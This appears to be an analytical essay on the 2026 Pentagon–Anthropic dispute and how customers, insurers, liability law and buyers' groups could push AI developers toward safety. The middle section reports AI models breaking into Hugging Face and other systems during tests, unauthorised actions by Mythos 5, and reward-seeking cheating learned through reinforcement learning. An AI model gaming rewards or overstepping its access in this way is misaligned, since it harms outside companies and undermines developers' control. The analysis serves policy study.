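American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how their dispute arose.

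In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

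Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said the Pentagon had many other sellers who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from government work, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case, pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

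Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* said that Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly just agreed to supply its model for classified work without restrictions, and urged Google and OpenAI to refuse alongside Anthropic. Because there were so few frontier models, developers who refused together would have had a strong position. Amodei refused on 26 February, but no joint refusal followed. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as effectively replacing Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings.

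OpenAI said it had secured the same core limits as Anthropic and that the Pentagon should offer identical terms to every developer, TechTarget reported. Amodei told staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Just Security argues that even the developer has no practical way to check how the military uses a model inside classified systems.

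### How much of the pressure was buying power

The Pentagon's contract was worth about $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which had just passed $19 billion, according to Goldman. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another seller.

Losing other customers was a far more serious threat to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's finance chief told a court the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions from Pentagon work. Like a factory expelled under the Bangladesh Accord, Anthropic would have lost many customers at once, but these customers had not agreed to the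 rule, and Anthropic was being punished for keeping a safety limit.

The Pentagon found other developers for its classified work, at least one of which reportedly set no restrictions, but Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract.

The government also found Claude hard to give up. In its operations in Iran during the dispute, the military was using a targeting system that included Claude, Goldman reports, citing The Washington Post. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A day after he signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defending computer systems, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

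### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism. In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

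Judge Lin's order stressed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once it was on military systems, so the two limits were only promises in a contract. The appeals court instead stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once refused tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both can be true, because training can make a model refuse a request even if nobody at the developer can step in.

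The appeals court also held that a company's actions can make it a supply chain risk, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling treats open, legitimate licence terms as hostile acts. CCIA backed Anthropic in court and is a trade group for technology companies, which have an interest in a narrower reading of the law.

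For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of military work, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures also remains in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the appeals ruling survives, a developer that limits what the military may do with its model will risk losing other customers too.

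### What consumers did

Consumers reacted within a day. On Saturday 28 February, almost four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT as on the day before, according to estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's US downloads rose 51% that day. Claude became the top app in Apple's US store, and on 2 March more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT for the first time.

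These figures make the reaction look bigger than it was. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so four times as many can still be a small share of users. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

Payment records are better evidence of a lasting change. Indagari, a research firm that analyses card transactions from about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026 (EMARKETER, *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*). In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used Indagari's data to report a rise of about 75% since January. The two figures may start from different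 dates, or some new subscribers may have left by June. Either way, Claude kept much of its gain.

But Claude's growth began before the dispute became public. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) reports that consumer spending on Claude started to rise sharply around the end of 2025. EMARKETER credits new products and viral marketing, as well as the dispute, for the surge in subscriptions, which was steepest from late January through February. Anthropic had also run Super Bowl advertisements and released a feature for importing memories into Claude, which made switching easier.

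Several motives could explain the move to Claude:

| Possible motive | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Anthropic's safety limits | Downloads jumped as news of the refusal spread | Anthropic had weakened its main safety policy four days earlier |
| Politics | Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" | App data do not record users' politics |
| Publicity | US downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved, rose 9% in a day, against a usual 2% | Claude's downloads rose far more |
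| A better product | Spending on Claude was already rising in December | Product quality cannot explain a jump on one weekend |

The dispute almost certainly caused most of that weekend's jump in downloads, but probably only part of the growth in subscriptions. Dislike of Trump and dislike of autonomous weapons would have led people to make the same switch, and no survey or payment record separates the two motives.

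Concern about catastrophe is unlikely to have drawn consumers to Claude. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy the day Amodei met Hegseth, and consumers flocked to Claude that same week, even though the policy had much more to do with catastrophe than the contract terms did. Most of them had probably heard only about the military dispute.

### What businesses did

Businesses were moving towards Anthropic too, and they had also started early. The card issuer Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each developer. The figures for December and January come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, and those for April from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026):

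| Businesses paying for | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 19.5% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI | 36.8% | 35.9% | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points in January and then about five points a month until April. The dispute could explain that acceleration, but so could the success of Anthropic's coding product, which had gone viral early in the year and was already driving adoption, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026).

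Most of the companies that started paying Anthropic were not leaving OpenAI. Between January and April, Anthropic's share rose by about 15 points while OpenAI's fell by less than four, so on balance no more than a quarter of Anthropic's gain came from OpenAI's losses. In February, Axios reported that 79% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic. That can't be right, because 79% of OpenAI's customers would be 28% of all the businesses, and only 19.5% paid Anthropic. The figure is probably reversed, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Companies that pay both can move work from one to the other without cancelling anything, and Ramp's count would miss it.

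Cost and reliability seem to matter most to these companies. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned that Anthropic might lose its lead because its prices were high, its service had worsened as computing power ran short, and it earned more when customers used more tokens than they needed. According to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, Uber had already spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* adds that OpenAI's coding tool does the same work for less money and that switching costs little.

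Even companies that praise a developer's safety may be praising its predictable products rather than its efforts to prevent a catastrophe. VentureBeat argues that businesses prefer Claude because Anthropic's safety work makes it more predictable. It cites a director at the security company Palo Alto Networks who said that Anthropic took safety and security more seriously than other developers. For a company with thousands of programmers, "safety" in this sense means fewer unpleasant surprises in its own software. A developer could provide this kind of safety and still take large risks with its next model.

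In the clearest individual cases, customers pulled back from Anthropic. One partner switched from Claude to a rival's model for a deployment at the US Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future sales. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved its $10 million contract because of "the situation" with the Pentagon. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million stalled. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

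Anthropic reported these losses while asking courts for protection, so it had a strong incentive to include them all. But the government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and in many cases looking to end it. The paused contract, the halved contract and the stalled talks total about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time.

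These customers were worried about their own relations with the government, not about Claude's safety. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. As with Y2K and GM food, businesses responded to a private loss, but this time the loss gave them a reason to avoid the developer that had kept a limit.

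Some companies supported Anthropic through their trade associations. Several associations told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts, had to rework products that contained Claude, and feared similar treatment. They objected to the government's sudden, unexplained power over suppliers, not to autonomous weapons.

### When models broke into other companies' systems

The summer's incidents were much closer to the dangers people mean when they talk about losing control of AI. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) describes the two companies' explanations in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue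 agent hacks*. Google and Meta later confirmed break-ins by their own models, as The Indian Express and CNN reported, and further disclosures followed until October.

OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model may learn to get the reward by cheating or causing harm. Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was connected to the internet. The nonprofit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's case and concluded that the models were trying to get a high score, not pursuing a long-term plan.

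These incidents mostly harmed outsiders rather than the developers' customers. By contrast, companies that withdraw faulty customer-service agents are responding to harm to their own business.

A company that suspended its use of a model or demanded new terms after the incidents would have little reason to announce it, so public reports are a poor guide to how many did. One very large customer expanded its use of AI instead. On 1 September, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Officials had probably planned the rollout long before, so it doesn't show that they weighed the incident and dismissed it, but the incident evidently didn't stop them.

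Customers also could not easily avoid the problem by changing developer, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported incidents. They could compare how quickly each developer had noticed its incidents and how much it had disclosed, but a developer that disclosed more would look worse to anyone who only counted incidents.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of the reaction

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The slowdown began in the same quarter as the disclosures, but the timing alone doesn't show that customers were reacting to them.

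Most of the fall in the growth rate comes from the larger starting figure. The growth rates imply that Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of nearly $7 billion. If it had added the same amount again, growth would still have fallen to about 59%. Instead, it added about $5.4 billion, roughly a fifth less.

That smaller increase could have several causes. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could grow only as fast as it added computers. During the shortage, other customers would have used any capacity that worried customers gave up. Companies were also trying to control their AI costs.

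OpenAI's figures are even harder to interpret. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December. But that figure depends on how it is calculated. Goldman said in March that OpenAI multiplied its latest four weeks of sales by 12, which leaves out four weeks of the year. Scaling up the latest week alone would have given $30 billion at the time, instead of the $25 billion this method produced.

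In September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was widely reported as $70 billion, but Axios reported in October that this figure included the full value of sales through partners. Anthropic counts its sales the same way. If a cloud company sells $100 of Claude and keeps $16, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue. OpenAI's lower figure leaves out its partners' share, so comparing it with Anthropic's revenue can mislead even when both figures are accurate.

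Price cuts can also hide growth in usage. In early September, OpenAI's finance chief credited lower prices for an increase in users, according to The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*. If a developer cuts its prices by a third and its customers use 50% more, its revenue stays the same. Flat revenue in October and November could therefore mean that customers were leaving, or that they were using more at lower prices.

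The revenue figures rule out a mass exit by Anthropic's customers, because many of them could have cut their spending immediately and total sales still rose by billions. A small exit could have gone unnoticed, because if customers who supplied 2% of third-quarter revenue had left over the incidents, Anthropic would have lost about $340 million, far less than the ordinary variation in its growth.

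### Why developers paused some training

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both described the pauses as responses to the incidents. OpenAI also set up a system that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve it in that time. Anthropic built a similar one and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

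Pressure from their own staff may have mattered too. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. That is plausible, but the developers had another strong reason to act: a model had just broken into another company, and nobody could be sure the next one wouldn't do the same.

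Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, so they had reason to reassure investors and regulators. Amodei attributed Anthropic's November training delay to security and alignment, meaning work to make models behave as their developers intend.

In Nolan's account, customers gave developers a reason not to slow down too much. OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety while trying not to fall so far behind that customers would leave for a more capable rival. That worry has some basis, since Anthropic grew among businesses that wanted its most advanced models. Customers who wanted the pauses to last longer would have had to tell the developers, who would mostly have inferred the opposite from their sales figures.

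## What customer pressure would need in order to work

Customers who want a developer to be more careful can stop buying (exit) or demand change (voice). Economists have compared the two in a model of pollution, which is a fair comparison for AI risk here because each buyer adds very little to the harm, and almost all of what they add falls on other people.

### Why a boycott tends to achieve less than a vote

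*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models many similar firms selling the same product. A firm can stay dirty and do harm worth *h*, or pay a fixed cost *d* to become clean. Society gains from the change whenever *h* is larger than *d*. Some people in the model are selfish, and others are "socially responsible", meaning they give other people's welfare a weight λ, between 0 and 1, in their decisions.

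In the model, voice is a binding shareholder vote. Someone who owns a millionth of a firm bears only a millionth of the cleaning cost, so even a shareholder who puts a tiny weight λ on others' welfare votes for whatever is best overall. If most shareholders care about others at all, the firms make the right choice.

A boycott asks much more of each person. Boycotters pay a higher price for clean goods, while their absence lowers the price of dirty goods and selfish consumers buy more of them. If a fraction *v* of consumers joins, the share of firms that become clean is

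*v* − (*d* ÷ *tN*) × *v*(1 − *v*)

where *N* is the number of firms and *t* measures how steeply the price falls as people buy more. When *d* ÷ *tN* is one half, a boycott by 10% of consumers turns 5.5% of firms clean. When it is above 1, a small boycott turns none of them clean.

Few people would join a boycott anyway. In the model, nobody boycotts unless the harm, multiplied by the highest λ in the population, is at least three-quarters of the cleaning cost. If the most generous consumers have a λ of 0.1, meaning they weigh a stranger's welfare at a tenth of their own, the harm must be at least 7.5 times the cost. *Exit vs. Voice*, a plain summary by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales of an earlier version of the paper, concludes that people as concerned as those in experiments would not boycott at all unless the pollution were extremely harmful.

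An AI catastrophe would be extremely harmful, so a generous executive might well meet that threshold. But the consumers in the model spend their own money, know exactly how much harm each firm does, and can commit publicly to a boycott. Without that commitment, they would be tempted to return to the cheaper dirty goods once firms had paid to clean up, and firms that foresaw this would not clean up. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that visible promises are easier to keep. When Unilever said in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year, anyone could check whether it had. A company that promised to use less Claude would find it harder to prove that it had done so, especially if it bought Claude through a cloud provider.

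Broccardo and colleagues cite research finding that successful boycotts mostly damage a company's reputation in the media and have less effect on its sales. The surge in ChatGPT deletions in February 2026 fits this pattern, since it drew far more attention than a 2% fall in daily users normally would. An older study of 90 boycotts found that 24 achieved at least part of their aim.

### Customers without a vote

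The result about voice depends on shareholders' votes, which customers don't have. Broccardo and colleagues mention that customers can complain, but their model leaves complaints out. A developer can ignore a complaint, whereas the firms in the model must obey the vote.

Customer pressure does resemble voting in one way, because a developer that changes a practice for all its customers spreads the cost over all of them. Take again a company worth $10 billion that spends $20 million a year with a developer whose revenue is $68 billion, and whose chief executive sees a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose an outside safety audit costs the developer $10 million a year (a guess) and it raises its prices to recover the money. The company pays about $3,000 of that, which is worth it to the company if the audit lowers the 10% risk by even one part in 340,000. Giving up AI would cost the same company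 $5 million a year.

The developer still has to agree, and the most likely reason it would is fear of losing customers. The AI market differs from the model's competitive market, where a firm can always find another buyer at the going price. Broccardo and colleagues discuss a dominant employer whose workers refuse to work for a dirty firm. If enough of them refuse, the employer cleans up and the workers lose nothing, because it would rather pay *d* than lose them.

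Developers are in a somewhat similar position. Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in early 2026 on the computing that served its customers, so losing a dollar of direct sales could cost it up to 85 cents. If customers who provide 5% of a developer's $68 billion in annual revenue threaten to leave, and others would replace 90% of their spending, the developer could lose about $290 million a year at 85 cents per lost dollar. If it believes the threat, it should accept any demand that costs less than that.

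An audit or a duty to report incidents would probably cost far less, but a delay to a new model might not. If a six-week delay set back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, it would reduce revenue by about $2.5 billion a quarter at the growth rate of the third quarter of 2026. Even a tenth of that is about $1 billion a year. Customers are therefore much more likely to win information and checks than delays, at least until they form a large group.

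### Audits that buyers could require

Buyers can check very little of what a developer tells them about frontier risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check these claims for them. Auditors would see confidential information under secure conditions, verify the developer's safety claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally. They would cover risks such as criminal misuse, models that pursue the wrong goal, theft of a model, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

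Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 was the highest anyone had reached in January 2026. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and rely less on the developer's word. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the developer had deceived them about anything important, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at Level 3 or 4.

A one-sentence contract clause could require the developer to hold a current Level 2 audit from an accredited auditor and show customers the result. A purchasing manager who knows nothing about AI safety could enforce it. Buyers would benefit because thousands of customers could rely on one good assessment, and each could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care if sued. Careful developers would benefit too, because careless rivals can currently make the same safety claims and spend less.

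Even so, Brundage and colleagues doubt that customers would ask for enough audits. Some developers do not focus on business customers, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. has not made selling a priority. Others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and two work for a company that insures AI. Their doubts are more convincing because they would gain from a boom in audits.

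Audits can also fail even when buyers demand them. The brands that bought from Rana Plaza had monitored their suppliers. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors, like the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Audit results may also go out of date within days or weeks, when the developer changes the model.

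The hardest problem is choosing a standard to audit against. Existing law mostly requires developers to have a safety policy and lets them decide what it says. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its policy, but the developer can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Buyers would have to write minimum requirements into their contracts, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before the developer uses it internally.

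### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to prevent them. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two examples. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests and safety ratings. The company that insures American nuclear plants employs engineers to inspect them and bases premiums partly on what they find. But insurance also makes people less careful, since somebody else pays for their mistakes, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

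Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers who get hurt stop buying, which gives a seller a reason to be careful even without insurance, but outsiders have no purchases to withdraw. Insurance can therefore add most where an accident is rare, large and harms outsiders. Trout's example, written before the incidents of 2026, is a model that escapes from a test and commits major cybercrimes before its developer catches it.

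Insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their coverage (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked theirs (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). But most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, Rosanes (2026) reported in September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. AI agents have also reopened the question of what counts as a hack, which cyber insurers spent years settling (Claims Journal 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI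 Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

When insurers exclude AI losses, the company that uses AI bears them, which might make it a more demanding customer. Insurers also excluded losses from the Year 2000 bug and pressed policyholders to repair their computers, Trout notes. But a company that uses AI cannot repair a developer's model the way those policyholders could repair their own software.

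Insurance also covers mainly ordinary losses. Policies already exclude most catastrophes through clauses on war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Nobody can insure against human extinction, though precautions against smaller disasters may also make extinction less likely.

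Trout, who works for an AI insurer and is one of Brundage's co-authors, therefore wants a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and barring them from buying it from their own insurance subsidiaries. Insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million, so the government would press the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if they did not. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents and so have a reason to watch those rivals.

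Insurers told Trout that smaller policies of this kind might have annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of $68 billion in revenue. Insurers would be guessing roughly at the price, because they have almost no record of AI disasters to base it on. The premium could still discourage some risky activity if it rose with the scale of a developer's operations. Customers could help by asking for proof of cover, but they are unlikely to create such a market by themselves.

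### Making developers pay for the harm

Strict liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it however careful they were, whereas ordinary negligence law requires the victim to show that somebody was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who must pay if the animal hurts somebody. American courts apply a similar rule to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with explosives.

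Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI is ultrahazardous because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for the world's computer systems. Porcaro cites the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Reuters, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agent was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agent seems to have taken little of value, mainly the answers to a test, but a more sensitive target would have been just as exposed.

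Strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause to others, so it works whether or not any customer is worried. It could also change what customers buy. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will add the expected cost to its prices, so a more careful rival can charge less. Purchasing managers who never think about catastrophe would then favour the careful developer because it was cheaper.

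Insurance would also work better under strict liability, where developers pay for accidents even if they weren't negligent. Trout points out that under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customers meet a low industry standard or win in court. A single insurer covering the whole industry might even prefer the standard to stay low. Under strict liability, the insurer has to prevent accidents to save money.

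Some senators from both parties want to go further and make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That would give buyers a self-interested reason to ask what a model can do, though they would probably worry most about misuse by their own staff and agents.

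Kahn lists three objections. Strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push developers into their customers' businesses. Strict liability would work poorly for the largest disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns and no courts would be left after an extinction. It would deter a $10 billion accident much better. The worry about open-source AI makes sense because a developer that publishes a model cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so liability might lead it to stop publishing. A developer liable for whatever an insurance company does with its model might also prefer to handle the claims itself so that it could control the work. Strict liability could then leave fewer independent customers to exert pressure.

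### Government purchasing rules

A government can demand safety from its suppliers without first persuading its competitors, and it has a duty to people outside the transaction. Brundage and colleagues propose that agencies buy AI only from developers that have passed an audit at a stated level, with the strictest requirements in health and defence. They also want developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Because the audit would examine the whole company, private customers would benefit too.

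Such a rule has limited force if it covers only the government's own spending. Even the Pentagon's contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and some developers sell nothing to governments, as Brundage and colleagues concede. Anthropic's main fear in 2026 was that every defence contractor would have to drop it too. A safety requirement that also covered contractors would be far stronger.

Pressure from government buyers would also be more dangerous if misused, since the Pentagon used this kind of pressure to remove limits on the use of a model. An agency that urgently wanted a new model could waive its own rule. Congress could guard against this by writing the audit requirement into law and making agencies publish any waiver.

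### A buyers' group and competition law

Private buyers could copy the Bangladesh Accord and agree on shared contract terms. A useful clause would require a current audit and prompt notice of any serious incident, even one that harmed only outsiders. It could also require the developer to give notice before weakening its safety policy. Like the 680 companies that would each rather let the others quit, buyers might each prefer to leave the effort to others. They could therefore agree that the terms would become binding only once buyers with enough combined spending had joined.

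Competition law complicates this, because American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and many members would be competitors. Courts accept much joint buying. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. A joint refusal to buy is riskier, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the court rejected a claim by the National Society of Professional Engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until their fees rose.

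Some precedents favour the buyers. The court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), though companies bargaining over their own supplies would struggle to present themselves as political protesters. In a much closer parallel to an AI safety clause, the Justice Department said in 2011 that it would not challenge a plan for universities to require their branded clothing to be made in factories with decent labour standards.

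Developers have a similar problem when they try to cooperate. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of a competition case may deter them from joint safety work, even if they would win it. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed, and Felstead proposes new legal protections. The US competition agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. The same uncertainty could lead a nervous company lawyer to keep a customer out of a buyers' group.

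The safest design is probably for a nonprofit to publish a model clause that any developer can meet. Each company would decide for itself whether to use the clause and whom to buy from, and members would not discuss prices or how much they planned to buy. But the group would give up the threat that made the Accord strong, which was that a supplier could lose every member at once. Organisers who wanted to keep that threat could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, as the backers of the clothing plan did.

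Set against the conditions that mattered in other industries, the proposals have different gaps:

| Condition | Audits | Insurance | Strict liability | Government rules | Buyers' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers bear the loss or the shame | No | Partly, through exclusions | Developers bear it instead | Partly, through voters | Only after a scandal |
| Buyers can check the standard | Yes, within limits | Insurers check | Courts judge after the harm | Yes, with audits | Yes, with audits |
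| A few buyers hold much of the demand | No | A few insurers might | Unnecessary | Mainly in defence | Yes, if large ones join |
| Suppliers cannot easily sell elsewhere | No | Only under a mandate | Yes, if the law covers every sale | Only if contractors must comply | Partly |
| Promises are enforceable | By contract | By refusing cover | By courts | By loss of contracts | By arbitration |

Audits and liability would probably work better together. Buyers have little reason to demand audits while accidents cost them and their suppliers nothing, and insurers cannot price liability sensibly without something like an audit.

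### How developers could avoid the pressure

A developer could use investors' money to keep operating while customers complained, and Google and Meta can fund models with advertising. But Anthropic's investors are counting on future customers, so a visible loss of customers would hurt its ability to raise money as well as its sales.

Customers have much less influence over Google or Meta, although many indirectly own shares in them. A company could ask its pension fund's managers to vote for outside audits at technology firms the fund owns shares in. This kind of voice works in the model, but it would fail at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes, as Broccardo and colleagues point out.

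A developer could also keep its best model for its own use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so contract clauses about the products customers buy would not have covered it. An audit of the whole company would help, if the developer still needed its customers enough to accept one. If a developer came to earn more by using its best models than by selling them, its customers would lose their bargaining power, though its staff might still have some. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by workers to be more effective than one by consumers where skilled workers are hard to replace, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

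If a buyers' group cut its AI purchases, less worried buyers could use the capacity it gave up, especially while developers are short of computing power. Losing a customer will matter more to developers once the new data centres open, so a group formed during the shortage might win little at first and gain influence later.

Developers that sell directly to the public or to their customers' own clients would also depend less on corporate buyers. Customers that compete with these developers would have a commercial reason to join a buyers' group, but that reason might distort the group's demands. For example, a financial software company threatened by Claude could use a safety clause to slow a rival, which competition law is meant to prevent.

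Buyers as well as sellers could get round the group by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that found the closed developers' audited models too expensive could run one instead, and there might be no seller to negotiate with. Companies that pay for the most advanced models would lose some capability by switching. Anybody can test an open-weight model without its maker's permission, so buyers could know more about it than about a closed one. But nobody could recall it if a later test found something dangerous, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are mostly for closed models.

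The group might also ask for the wrong things. Companies lose time when a model refuses legitimate work, so a group that began with safety audits could end up pressing for fewer refusals and less monitoring. The Pentagon used its buying power to press for looser limits. The Accord reduced a similar danger by giving trade unions as many seats as brands on its governing committee. An AI buyers' group could give seats to independent safety researchers and let them take a developer or a member to arbitration. Its founding agreement could also bar it from negotiating over what models refuse to do.

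A few companies could apply this pressure alone. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and cloud providers handled 48% of its revenue, about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. If Amazon sold only models with a current audit, that requirement would cover every company that buys Claude through Bedrock. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), American law has generally let a company acting alone choose whom it deals with, so Amazon would avoid much of the legal risk that a group would face.

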